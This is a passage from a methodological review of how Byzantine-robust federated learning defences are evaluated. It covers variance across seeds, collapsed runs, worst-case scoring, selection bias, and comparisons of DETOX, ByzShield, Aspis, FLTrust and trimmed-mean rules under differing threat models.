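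Neither summary replaces the full table, which lets readers drop an attack, change the weights or check the arithmetic. The CIFAR-10 results for TQ include the accuracy under each attack, so readers can see that 5 of the 21 printed worst-case values are not the lowest in their row. With four Byzantine clients, the trimmed mean's worst case is printed as 61.97%, but its accuracy under IPM is 46.76%. TQ is still first after correction, and its lead over the next best rule grows from 6.5 points to 14.9.

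## Averages over repeated runs

Each accuracy in a mean or minimum over attacks is usually itself an average over several training runs with the same attack and defence. Experimenters repeat the training because the final accuracies of two such runs can differ by a few tenths of a point or by eighty points.

### What changes from one run to the next

A run is one complete training, and its seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator. Depending on how the experimenter wrote the program, a new seed can change

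- the model's initial weights,
- the division of the data among the clients,
- which clients are Byzantine, and which clients take part in each round,
- the batches that each client draws,
- any random choices by the attack, such as Gaussian noise, or by the defence, such as the groups in bucketing.

Two runs with the same seed can also differ. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can grow over thousands of steps.

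Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several of these sources separately, in ordinary training without attackers. On five tasks, they varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. Automatic searches for good settings, such as the learning rate, added on average about as much variance as the initial weights. The sources interact, so their variances do not add up to the total.

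In federated experiments, the division of the data probably matters even more, because it also determines which data is lost to honest training when some clients are Byzantine. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in oilfield networks, split network traffic among ten sites with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Across seeds, a site held between 6,572 and 38,532 records, and between 14% and 95% of its records were attacks on the network. The amount of information lost when an attacker controls one site can therefore vary widely.

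### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose R runs give the accuracies A₁, …, A_R, with mean Ā. Their standard deviation is

s = √( Σ (Aᵣ − Ā)² / (R − 1) ).

The standard deviation, s, describes how far a single run typically lies from the mean. More runs give a better estimate of s but do not make it smaller. The standard error of the mean, s/√R, describes how far the mean of R runs typically lies from the mean of infinitely many, and it shrinks as R grows. With five runs, the standard error is 0.45 times the standard deviation.

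The number after a "±" can be the standard deviation, the standard error, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. For five runs from a roughly normal distribution, that half-width is 2.78 standard errors, or 1.24 standard deviations. A result of "50 ± 10" therefore means a 95% interval from 38 to 62 if the 10 is a standard deviation, from 22 to 78 if it is a standard error, and from 40 to 60 if it is the half-width.

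However it is defined, the "±" reflects only what the experimenter let vary. *LiBRA* (2026), which tests ways of selecting trustworthy clients by their models' outputs, is an extreme case. Each of its results is the median of three repeats of a single seed, and the repeats differ only because the hardware does not reproduce a run exactly. The number after "±" is the median of the standard deviations within the runs, so it describes how much accuracy fluctuated during training. It does not measure how the results would change with another division of the data or other Byzantine clients. The benchmark covers twelve combinations of data, model and attack, which helps, but a pattern that appears in all of them could still depend on the seed.

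### When some runs collapse

A mean describes a group of runs well if most of them end near it. Under attack, however, some runs may learn normally while others do no better than guessing. If three runs reach 90% and two reach 10%, the mean is 58% and the standard deviation is 44 points, but no run ended near 58%.

In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) test a defence of the same name, designed for the kind of federated learning that gives more weight to clients on whose data the model does badly. They compare it with other defences under seven attacks, with ten honest and four Byzantine clients in each round, and average the accuracy over the last ten rounds of each run. On MNIST, they report Krum's accuracy under ALIE as 63.99% ± 46.7 from three completed runs. Two runs at about 91% and one at about 10% would produce these figures.

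Sun and colleagues also report a figure that supports this reading, a 95% interval of 0.8 to 82.3 points for FUSE's lead over Krum on the same three seeds, with each defence facing its most damaging attack. They used the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed differences. With only three differences, the interval runs from the smallest to the largest. FUSE scored about 92% on these seeds, so Krum's scores ranged from about 10% to about 92%.

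Two of Krum's five runs under ALIE met the experiment's criterion for a collapse and stopped early, and the mean leaves them out. If they count as 10%, the mean falls from 64% over three seeds to 42% over all five. Krum then fails on three of the five seeds, and its median is 10%.

It would be more useful to report that Krum collapsed in three runs of five and reached about 91% in the other two. Even then, five runs are too few to estimate closely how often a defence collapses. If one run in five collapses on average, the chance of seeing no collapse in five runs is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A defence that never collapses in five runs may still have a collapse rate as high as 45%, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. The median of three runs, which *LiBRA* uses, can hide a collapse completely, because the median of 90, 90 and 10 is 90.

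High variance does not always come from the attack. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports the same result for Krum, 23.81 ± 10.01 over five seeds, under three untargeted attacks. Most likely, Krum rejected the false updates every time, so the spread came from differences in which honest client it selected.

### The minimum of the means and the mean of the minima

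With several attacks and several runs, an evaluator can calculate a worst-case score in two ways. Let acc(a, s) be the accuracy under attack a with seed s. The minimum over attacks of the mean over runs is

minₐ (1/R) Σₛ acc(a, s),

and the mean over runs of the minimum over attacks is

(1/R) Σₛ minₐ acc(a, s).

A small example shows how far apart they can be:

| Accuracy | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
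| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Attack B | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Lower of the two | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An attacker who commits to one attack leaves an average accuracy of 50%, while one who picks the most damaging attack for each seed leaves 10%. The mean of the per-seed minima can never exceed the lowest mean under a single attack, because the minimum on each seed is at most the accuracy under any one attack. The two scores are equal if one attack is the most damaging on every seed.

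Allouah and colleagues report the minimum of the means, while Sun and colleagues take the minimum within each seed and then average. The choice affects a comparison between two older defences, Krum and FLTrust, on AGNews, a set of news articles in four classes. In FLTrust, the server computes an update on a little clean data and trusts clients whose updates point in a similar direction. Krum leads FLTrust by 72.2% to 64.3% on the minimum of the means, but the two are nearly level on the mean of the minima, at 64.4% and 64.3%. FLTrust's score hardly changes because Min-Sum does the most damage on practically every seed, while the most damaging attack on Krum varies from seed to seed.

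The right order depends on what the attacker can know. Sun and colleagues describe their score as the accuracy an adversary can force by picking the best attack for each seed. But a real attacker gets only one training run, so it cannot try all seven attacks on that run and pick the best. It can know the initial model, which the server sends to every client, and perhaps how the data are divided, but not which batches the honest clients will draw later. If attack A in the example succeeds on even seeds because of a feature of the data that the attacker can see, the attacker can exploit this and 10% is the right figure. If it succeeds because of the batches, the right figure is 50%.

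An evaluator can separate the two cases by repeating runs on each of several data divisions. For each division, the evaluator averages each attack's scores over batches and takes the minimum over attacks. The evaluator then averages these minima over the divisions. In theory, the result lies between the two scores above. It corresponds to an attacker who knows the division and has time to simulate.

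Missing runs can reverse the order of the two scores. In Sun and colleagues' table, the trimmed mean has a mean of minima of 37.1% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, but a mean of 25.5% under Min-Max alone. This would be impossible if both figures covered the same seeds. The 37.1% covers the two seeds on which the trimmed mean survived all seven attacks, and the 25.5% covers the three on which it survived Min-Max.

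Leaving out collapsed runs mostly benefits competing defences, but on AGNews it also benefits FUSE. Under sign flipping, FUSE collapsed on one of five seeds, and its score of 77.8% is the average of the other four. Counting the collapsed seed as 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four classes, lowers the score to 67.3% and cuts FUSE's lead over Krum from 13.4 points to 2.8.

### Selection bias and fresh seeds

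The minimum of several noisy means tends to be too low. Suppose five attacks are equally strong, each leaving a true mean accuracy of 60%, and single runs have a standard deviation of 20 points. With five independent runs per attack, each mean has a standard error of 20/√5, or 8.9 points. The lowest of five independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.163 standard deviations below their common mean, so the reported minimum is about

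60 − 1.163 × 8.9 ≈ 50%.

The 10 missing points are entirely due to chance, because the evaluator picked the attack whose runs happened to be unluckiest for the defence and then reported those same runs.

This bias penalises noisy defences. If another defence also has a true accuracy of 60% under all five attacks but a standard deviation of only 2 points, its minimum will be about 59%, so it will appear 9 points better than the equally good but noisier defence. Testing more attacks increases the bias, to about 14 points with ten attacks instead of five. More runs reduce it, to 5 points with 20 runs per attack and 2 points with 100. If one attack is far stronger than the rest, the bias is very small because chance has little influence on which attack gives the lowest accuracy.

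In the same example, the mean of the minima would be about 23 points too low if the attacker cannot foresee the differences between runs. More runs would not help, because this score takes the minimum over single runs before averaging.

An evaluator can avoid selection bias by choosing the attack on one set of seeds and reporting the accuracy under that attack on fresh seeds. For example, the evaluator might run all five attacks on seeds 1 to 5, select the one with the lowest mean accuracy, and run only that attack on seeds 6 to 25. The mean over the new seeds is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy under the selected attack. The evaluator should also publish the selection runs, since another attack may be stronger.

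The same precaution applies to any other choice based on results, such as the strength of an attack or the threshold of a defence. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which combines robust aggregation with the Muon optimiser, chooses its learning rates on one seed and reports results on five others.

### Two attacks on the trimmed mean

In the NNM experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the plain trimmed mean had its lowest accuracy under sign flipping (27.45% ± 8.83) and its second lowest under label flipping (36.87% ± 21.43). These ranges overlap, so sign flipping may not be the stronger attack.

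The second "±" is too large to be a standard error. If 21.43 were a standard error, the standard deviation would be 48 points. Five accuracies with a mean of 36.87%, none above 98%, can vary that much only if at least one is about 2% or lower. Guessing gives about 10%, and each accuracy is the best of 800 rounds, so a value of 2% is practically impossible. The "±" is therefore a standard deviation or something of similar size.

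If it is a standard deviation and all the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√((8.83² + 21.43²)/5) ≈ 10.4 points.

The gap itself is 9.4 points, less than one standard error.

The runs are not fully independent, however, because every attack used seeds 1 to 5. Shared seeds allow a paired comparison, which subtracts the two accuracies seed by seed and looks only at the differences. If some seeds are hard for the trimmed mean under either attack, this difficulty cancels out. With s₁ and s₂ as the two standard deviations and ρ as the correlation between the results across seeds, the standard error of the gap is

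√((s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)/R).

Calculating ρ requires the results for each seed, which are not needed to find the smallest possible standard error of the gap. From the published figures, that minimum is 5.6 points, when ρ is 1. The gap is therefore at most 1.7 standard errors, and a t-test on five pairs requires 2.8 at the usual 5% level. So these runs cannot show which of the two attacks is stronger. If runs were independent and varied this much, an evaluator would need almost 50 per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9.4 points.

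Other conclusions from the same table are well supported. With NNM, the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy over the attacks is 79.04% ± 9.19, about 52 points higher than without NNM, and the standard error of that difference is under 6 points if the runs are independent. The ranking of the best defences is less certain. The geometric median with NNM has a lowest accuracy of 75.27% ± 2.69, which is 3.8 points below the trimmed mean with NNM, and the standard error of that difference is 4.3 points.

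### How many runs recent papers use

Older papers on Byzantine attacks range from three runs per result, in the work of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, to 50 in the experiments of Fang and colleagues. In recent papers, five is common:

| Work | Runs per result | What follows "±" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allouah and colleagues | 5 seeds | probably the standard deviation |
| *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* | 5 seeds | standard deviation |
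| *Byzantine-Robust Muon* | 5 seeds | standard deviation |
| Sun and colleagues | 5 seeds, but 1 when testing FUSE's components | standard deviation |
| *LiBRA* | 3 repeats of 1 seed | median standard deviation within a run |

Results from one seed deserve caution, even in an otherwise careful paper. Sun and colleagues used a single seed to test how much each part of FUSE contributes. On CIFAR-10, adding the part that adjusts the step size raised accuracy under the worst attack from 70.1% to 77.5%. In their main experiment on the same data, FUSE's accuracy under the worst attack had a standard deviation of 9.1 points across seeds, which is larger than this gain. They used the same seed with and without this part, which makes the comparison fairer, but another seed might give a much smaller gain.

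Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, found that a result was no longer statistically significant when they added seeds. They tested defences against backdoors in federated intrusion detection, where a lower attack success rate is better. In a pilot with three seeds, one variant of their own defence, RepGuard, seemed to have a large and significant advantage over FLTrust on one data set. With six seeds, the attack success rate was 40% against the RepGuard variant and 59% against FLTrust, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). In another setting, the attack success rate against RepGuard rose from 36% with three seeds to 48% with six. They used six seeds for all their main results.

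Six seeds have a practical advantage over five, because a two-sided sign-flip test on five seeds can never reach the 5% level. This simple paired test, which is unrelated to the attack of a similar name, assumes that if two defences are equally good, each difference between them is as likely to be positive as negative. If one defence wins on all five seeds, the p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. With six, the smallest possible value is 0.031. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, FUSE beat FLTrust on all five seeds for each of their three image data sets, yet every p-value was 0.0625.

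Sun and colleagues' bootstrap intervals for the same comparisons all exclude zero, but bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few seeds. With five pairs, they are typically about two thirds as wide as intervals based on the t-distribution. With one pair, they have no width, as in the reported interval of 49.14 to 49.14 for FUSE's lead over one rival on AGNews.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible, including the split into training and test data and the search for good settings. If every run uses the same data split, extra runs make the average more precise for that split only. Comparisons can still be paired if each new seed changes everything and all defences use the same seeds. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) pairs its runs by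 giving all five methods the same data division, attacker identities, participant schedule and batch order for a given seed. Pairing also requires the attack and the defence to have their own random number generators, because otherwise one extra random draw by a defence would change all later batches.

Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend larger or repeatedly resampled test sets, because much of the variation in their experiments comes from the limited number of test examples. This sampling error matters less under attack. With MNIST's 10,000 test images, it gives an accuracy of 80% a standard error of only 0.4 points, while standard deviations between runs reach 21 points in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues.

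They also recommend accepting a new method only if it has a high enough probability of beating the old one in a single run. Byzantine experiments should report the number of collapses as well as the share of runs in which the new defence does better. Suppose a new defence reaches 92% in nine runs and collapses to 10% in the tenth, while the old one always reaches 90%. The new defence does better in nine runs out of ten, but its mean is only 83.8%, and most operators would prefer the old one.

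### What a results table should state

A reader can judge the averages in a table if the table or its caption gives the following:

- The number of runs started, completed and collapsed for each entry, and how the average treats the collapsed ones. Counting them at the accuracy they ended with, or at the rate for guessing, is safer than leaving them out.
- What a new seed changes and what stays fixed, and whether all attacks and defences share the same seeds.
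- Whether "±" means a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and whether it refers to variation between runs or between rounds of one run.
- Whether the worst-case score is the minimum of the means or the mean of the minima. If runs are missing, both should cover the same seeds.
- Which seeds served to choose the attacks and settings, and which served only for the final result.
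- The accuracy of every single run, in an appendix or a data file. For eleven defences, five attacks and five seeds this is 275 numbers, and from them readers can calculate either worst-case score, count the collapses and make paired comparisons themselves.

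## Comparing defences tested under different adversaries

Accuracies published in two papers may not be comparable, even if each is precise because it was measured over enough runs. Suppose one defence keeps 80% accuracy when a tenth of the clients send noise, and another keeps 60% when a third of the clients attack together and read every honest update. Nobody can tell from these numbers which defence is better. Published tests differ in how many attackers there are, what they know, whether they cooperate and what false values they send. For some defences, the result also depends on who picks the clients that the attacker controls.

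This last point matters most for defences that use redundancy, in which the server gives the same task to several clients and compares their answers. The server must own the data to do this, so these defences suit distributed learning but not federated learning. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, present two of them, Aspis and Aspis+. They also list the adversaries that the designers of seven defences, themselves included, used in their tests:

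| Defence | Choice of Byzantine clients | False values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRACO | most damaging | reversed gradient, constant vector |
| DETOX | random | ALIE, reversed gradient, constant vector |
| ByzShield | most damaging | ALIE, reversed gradient, constant vector |
| Bulyan | not applicable | an attack aimed at Bulyan |
| MultiKrum | not applicable | random noise with high variance |
| Aspis | uncoordinated, and most damaging | ALIE, IPM, reversed gradient |
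| Aspis+ | random, redrawn at intervals | ALIE, constant vector |

If MultiKrum and Bulyan had both kept 70% accuracy in these tests, Bulyan's result would be stronger evidence of robustness, because MultiKrum faced noise, which rules that resist outliers handle well.

"Not applicable" means that it makes no difference which clients the attacker controls. This holds when every client works on a random sample of the same data and the rule treats all clients alike. The choice does matter in federated learning with uneven data. For example, an attacker who controls the only client with many images of the digit 7 also removes most 7s from honest training.

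The entry for DRACO conflicts with *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020), which states that DRACO assumes randomly chosen attackers. DRACO's result is the same under either assumption because it gives each task to at least 2f + 1 clients, so the honest clients win every vote whichever f clients are Byzantine. For DETOX, the choice of Byzantine clients can reverse the conclusion.

### DETOX with fifteen clients

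*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduces the overhead of redundancy by using smaller groups. The server randomly splits the clients into groups of r, where r is odd, and keeps the same groups throughout training. In each round, all clients in a group compute the gradient on the same data, so the honest ones return identical vectors. The server takes the majority answer from each group and combines these answers with a robust rule. Rajput and colleagues report that DETOX raised accuracy by almost 40% over the same robust rules without it.

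In the main experiments by Konstantinidis and colleagues, 15 clients form five groups of three. Two Byzantine clients in the same group can decide that group's vote.

Suppose there are two Byzantine clients, placed at random. Of the 14 places open to one of them, two are in the other's group, so they share a group with probability 1/7. When they do, one of the five group results is false, so the average share of false results over all placements is 20%/7, or 2.9%. But the groups and the attackers stay the same throughout a training, so six trainings in seven never have a false group result, and the seventh may have one in every round. An evaluator who ran five trainings would have a 46% chance of seeing no damage.

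Four Byzantine clients can be placed in 1,365 ways, and a given group contains at least two of them in 210 of these, or 15.4%. An attacker who can choose the placement puts two Byzantine clients in each of two groups and corrupts 40% of the results. Random placement does this 6.6% of the time.

Without redundancy, two attackers corrupt 13.3% of the 15 updates and four corrupt 26.7%. The next table extends the comparison to seven attackers. The random-placement column follows from the same counting argument, and the other figures come from Konstantinidis and colleagues.

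| Byzantine clients among 15 | No redundancy | DETOX, random placement (average) | DETOX, worst placement | ByzShield, worst placement | Aspis, worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13.3% | 2.9% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 8.1% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 15.4% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 24.2% | 40% | 32% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 40% | 34.1% | 60% | 48% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 44.6% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

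Under random placement, DETOX has a smaller share of false results than a system without redundancy in every row. Under the worst placement, it has a larger share in every row except the three-attacker row, where the shares are equal. A paper that reported only one of these columns would be correct but would mislead readers who face the other adversary.

The worst placement does not refute Rajput and colleagues' claim, because their threat model assumes random placement. Their Byzantine clients may send anything, cooperate, and know the loss function and the current model, but the server draws the groups at random, so the attacker cannot arrange its clients to fit them. Their high-probability guarantee also requires r to be at least 3 + 2 log₂ f, which is 5 for two attackers and 7 for four. According to Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, the guarantee holds only when fewer than one client in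 40 is Byzantine. None of the rows above meets these conditions.

Random placement may not be a safe assumption if the attacker can learn about the groups during training. Two Byzantine clients can tell that they are in the same group because they receive the same data. An attacker whose clients are all in different groups could abandon one and break into others until it finds a match, and it has time to do this because the groups are fixed. Redrawing the groups in every round would prevent this, unless the attacker can see each new draw and change clients in time. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy assume an attacker who can do both.

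### Accuracy under strong and weak attacks

ByzShield and Aspis spread tasks among clients so that Byzantine clients rarely form a majority on a task. With 15 clients, any two clients in ByzShield share at most one of 25 tasks, so two attackers can corrupt at most 4% of the results. With the same number of clients, Aspis creates 455 tasks, one for every possible set of three clients, and each client works on 91. The server looks for the largest set of clients who agree with each other on every task they share. If there is only one such set, the server discards every client outside it.

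Byzantine clients who lie on all their tasks disagree with every honest client, so Aspis detects them. If there are f Byzantine clients, they do better to choose f honest clients and disagree only with those. The Byzantine clients and the remaining honest ones then form a set as large as the set of all honest clients. The server cannot tell which set is the honest one, so it falls back on majority votes and a median. Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that no attack can corrupt more tasks than this one, which corrupts half as many tasks as there are ways to choose three clients from 2f. With four Byzantine clients, that is 28 of 455 tasks.

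Konstantinidis and colleagues then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 15 clients. Under ALIE with the worst-case placement of attackers, Aspis's final accuracy was on average at least 35% higher than that of the coordinate-wise median and DETOX, with both two and four attackers. Reversed gradients did less harm, and most defences reached about 80% accuracy. DETOX fell short of this with four attackers, and they suggest this may be because 40% of its results were false.

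A simpler experiment with linear regression shows the reversal more clearly. Six attackers, placed to do the most damage to DETOX, sent reversed gradients. DETOX diverged in all 100 simulations. The geometric median without redundancy still converged, though much more slowly than Aspis, which needed 30 rounds. This agrees with the table, where six attackers corrupt 60% of DETOX's group results but only 40% of plain updates. Under ALIE, however, all the defences reached a very low loss in every simulation, because even the most damaging placement does little if the false values are harmless for that problem.

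In the "weak" tests of DETOX, Konstantinidis and colleagues spread the attackers as evenly as possible over the groups rather than placing them at random, so DETOX has no false results with up to five attackers. The random case that Rajput and colleagues studied therefore lies between the weak and strong tests. Konstantinidis and colleagues did use random attackers to test Aspis+, which needs smaller batches and shuffles its assignment in every round. In those tests, they report a lead of at least 15% under ALIE.

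Each training run in the ALIE tests with 15 clients and the worst placement was repeated with a second seed. Aspis gave almost the same accuracy both times, while the other defences varied noticeably. Two seeds are enough to show that a defence is unstable but not to measure how unstable it is. A lead of 35 points or more is probably too large to be explained by variation between seeds, but smaller gaps in the tests without repeats may not be.

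The paper's headline result is an accuracy advantage of 25%, averaged over strong and weak scenarios. Konstantinidis and colleagues do not explain the calculation. They highlight leads of 43% for Aspis in the strong scenario and 19% for Aspis+ in the weak one, which average 31%, so the 25% must include other results. It also combines two defences, each tested under the adversary it was designed for, whereas an operator has to install one of them before knowing which adversary will come. If the operator chooses Aspis+ and faces the strong attacker, neither lead applies, because Konstantinidis and colleagues left the worst placement against Aspis+ outside the scope of their work. The average also does not show that DETOX can be better or worse than no redundancy.

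### Why the attack may differ but the threat model may not

Someone might object that a comparison is fair only if every defence faces the same attack, because if Krum faces one attack and the median another, the difference in accuracy could come from the attacks rather than from the defences.

But a robustness claim concerns the worst case over A, the set of permitted strategies, so the value to compare is

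V(F) = min E[acc(F, a)], over all a in A.

The set A must be the same for both defences, but the strategy that gives the minimum can differ. In the seven-client example, the strongest attack on the median is to send two very low numbers, while the strongest attack on Krum is to send a pair near 7 and 6. Both attacks are in A, which contains any two numbers chosen by an attacker who sees the honest values. Testing both rules only with −1000 would miss Krum's weakness.

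The objection is still right about one thing. A search rarely finds the strongest attack, so the measured score, apart from sampling noise, is V(F) + g(F), where g(F) ≥ 0 is the amount by which the search fell short. The measured difference between two defences is

V(F₁) − V(F₂) + g(F₁) − g(F₂).

If the search for attacks on F₁ was poor, g(F₁) is large, and F₁ can appear to lead F₂ by 10 points when it is no better. A fair comparison therefore requires the same threat model and equal search effort.

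Equal effort in attacking each defence is hard to define, but a common procedure is a workable standard. Every defence faces the whole attack suite, including the attacks tailored to its rivals. Someone, preferably with no stake in the result, also examines each defence for its own weaknesses and is allowed the same number of full training runs for each. The number of attacks is a poor measure of effort because one well-aimed attack can do more damage than ten generic ones. Computing time is also a poor measure, as Fang and colleagues showed when they spent ten days on poisoned examples that barely affected the trimmed mean.

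Results obtained under different adversaries can sometimes be ranked. An attacker who chooses its clients can also choose them at random, so it is at least as strong as one with random placement. Suppose defence X does better against the stronger attacker than Y does against the weaker one. X can only do as well or better against the weaker attacker, and Y only as well or worse against the stronger one, so X is better against both. Aspis ranks above DETOX by this test. With four attackers, at most 6.2% of its results are false under any attack, while DETOX averages 15.4% under random placement, and the same order holds in every row of the table. ByzShield does not pass the test, because its 4% with two attackers is higher than DETOX's 2.9%, but it beats DETOX in every row when both face the worst placement.

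This argument needs more care with accuracies, because an attack gives only an upper limit on V(F). To show that X is better than Y, an evaluator needs an upper limit for Y, which a single good attack provides, and a lower limit for X, which no attack can provide. The proof for Aspis supplies such a limit, but only for the share of false results. For accuracy, the evaluator has to rely on a thorough search for attacks on X.

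### Authors who test their own defence

A designer who compares a new defence with older ones has an incentive to search hard for attacks on the older ones. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2021) did the opposite in *Aspis*, the first version of their work on redundancy. They designed an attack specifically for Aspis and proved that it was optimal, but acknowledge that nobody had designed one for ByzShield, their own earlier defence.

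By 2022, a search through every possible set of attackers had also found the exact worst case for ByzShield. This search is quick with 15 clients, because there are at most 6,435 sets of a given size. The worst-case columns for DETOX, ByzShield and Aspis in the 15-client table therefore reflect equally thorough searches.

The accuracy experiments are less even. Konstantinidis and colleagues fairly tried the same 35 learning-rate schedules for each method. But they used a batch size of 480 for DETOX and for the rules without redundancy in the 15-client tests, while the batch size for Aspis varied between experiments. It was 1,365 in most tests without ALIE, but they used 14,560 in the IPM test with four attackers because it performed better. The false vectors were standard ones, not tuned to each defence. About the same small effort therefore went into finding false values for each defence,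 and all the accuracies may be well above the true worst case. Their list of competitors in these experiments also omits ByzShield, the closest rival to Aspis.

### Clean data and extra computation

Some defences rely on resources that others do not have. FLTrust, for example, compares the clients' updates with one that the server computes on clean data. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) notes that such defences could work even when most clients are Byzantine, which the median and Krum cannot do.

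For FLTrust, the threat model must also state whether the attacker knows the server's clean examples, or at least what kind of data they are. An attacker with similar data can estimate the server's update and keep malicious updates close enough to its direction to be trusted. If the evaluator withholds this information from the attacker, FLTrust faces a weaker adversary than Krum does, because Krum uses no clean examples that could be hidden.

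Even with the same attacker, a comparison between FLTrust and the plain trimmed mean doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because only FLTrust uses clean examples held by the server. An evaluator can control for this by giving the trimmed mean the same examples, for instance to choose among saved models. The comparison should also include a model trained only on the clean examples. If FLTrust under attack does worse than that model, the server would be better off ignoring the clients.

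Redundancy needs extra computation. With a batch of 480 images and 15 clients, each client computes a gradient on 32 images without redundancy and on 96 with DETOX. Averaging over three times as many images reduces the standard deviation of a group's result to 58% (1/√3) of a single client's without redundancy. False values must then be closer to the honest ones to go unnoticed, so 20% false results in DETOX could do less harm than 13.3% false updates without redundancy.

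A fairer baseline would let each of the 15 clients work on 96 different images. Each update would be as precise as one of DETOX's group results, for the same work. With four attackers in the worst placement, the server would combine 15 updates, four of them false, whereas with DETOX it combines five group results, two of them false. DETOX would have no advantage in this case, although it might still be better if the attackers were placed at random.

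In the classifier experiments, Konstantinidis and colleagues let each method go through the training data 16 times. The redundant defences therefore computed three times as many gradients, and Aspis took up to five times as long to train. Because Aspis used batches of 14,560 images, it updated the model only about 55 times, against nearly 1,700 for the others. Fewer updates give an attacker fewer chances to interfere, but they also mean fewer steps of honest training, and Konstantinidis and colleagues blame the large batches for Aspis's weaker results against reversed gradients. A plot of accuracy against total computing time would be more useful for choosing between such systems than a single accuracy for each.

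### A server that misjudges the number of attackers

The trimmed mean, Krum and NNM need an estimate of f, and most experimenters supply the true value. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not use one. Even under the same attack, the trimmed mean therefore benefits from information that a real server would not have.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied what happens when the server's estimate, written f̂, is wrong. If f̂ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. If it is high enough, any rule built to withstand f̂ attackers has a robustness coefficient κ of at least

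f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

against the f that are actually present. With 16 clients and four attackers, this minimum is 0.5 when f̂ = 4 and 1.4 when f̂ = 7, so overestimating also has a cost.

The test used CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean, 16 clients, and Byzantine clients that send random noise. An α of 0.1 means the data is very uneven across clients, and an α of 10 means it is similar.

| f̂ | No attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
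| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% | 78.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

The last row also gives the median's result, because removing seven values from each end of 16 leaves the middle two, and their average is the median. On uneven data with four attackers, the trimmed mean therefore beats the median by 11 points if f̂ is correct and loses by 32 points if f̂ is one too low. Trimming four values from each end is the better choice for an operator who is sure that there are at most four attackers, and the median is better for one who is unsure.

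Noise is a mild test of a defence that underestimates the number of attackers. If each of four false values is equally likely to lie above or below the honest ones, all four lie on the same side in only one coordinate in eight on average. With f̂ = 3, a false value survives trimming only in those coordinates, but accuracy on similar data falls to 26%. A tailored attack would put all four on the same side in every coordinate.

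Noise may even have helped the trimmed mean on uneven data, where it did better with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%) at f̂ = 4. With noise, the rule removes false values at both ends instead of honest ones. Chen and colleagues' experiment therefore shows the harm a wrong estimate can do but provides little evidence about the worst case when the estimate is right.

When defences are compared, the threat model should state what the server knows about the number of attackers, f, and every defence should get the same information. If the server knows only that there are at most four attackers, the evaluator should keep f̂ at 4 and vary f from zero to four.

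### Common benchmarks

Li and colleagues observed that researchers had tested their rules with different data sets, attacks and settings, so they ran eight rules under the same five kinds of attack. They used 20 clients, five of them Byzantine. The table shows the accuracy for five of the rules on CIFAR-10, with FedAvg and data split evenly at random.

| Rule | IPM, ε = 0.5 | IPM, ε = 100 | Sign flipping | Label flipping | ALIE | Noise | Minimum |
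| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 54.5% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 75.6% | 71.9% | 54.5% |
| Median | 66.4% | 65.0% | 73.9% | 77.9% | 76.5% | 75.4% | 65.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.4% | 61.1% | 66.5% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 73.1% | 61.1% |
| Centred clipping | 77.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 69.8% | 78.5% | 24.7% | 10.0% |
| ClippedClustering | 78.8% | 78.4% | 78.0% | 63.1% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 63.1% |

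ClippedClustering is Li and colleagues' own rule. It shortens unusually long updates, sorts all updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. It leads in four of the six columns, but the median has a slightly higher minimum. Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so a 2-point gap is not enough to rank one rule above another.

This table supports a comparison far better than figures from separate papers would, because the number of attackers, the data and the model are the same in every row. Including both a short and a long version of IPM also helped, because with only the short version, centred clipping would have looked like one of the best rules against IPM. But Li and colleagues did not tune the attacks to each rule, so the minima may be far too high.

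The study includes one tailored attack, which targets only ClippedClustering. The attack keeps the false updates within the larger group while turning them as far as possible from the honest direction. With FedSGD and evenly split data, ClippedClustering tolerated 15% Byzantine clients with little harm, but training became unstable with more than 25%. With uneven data, 15% was enough to make the loss diverge.

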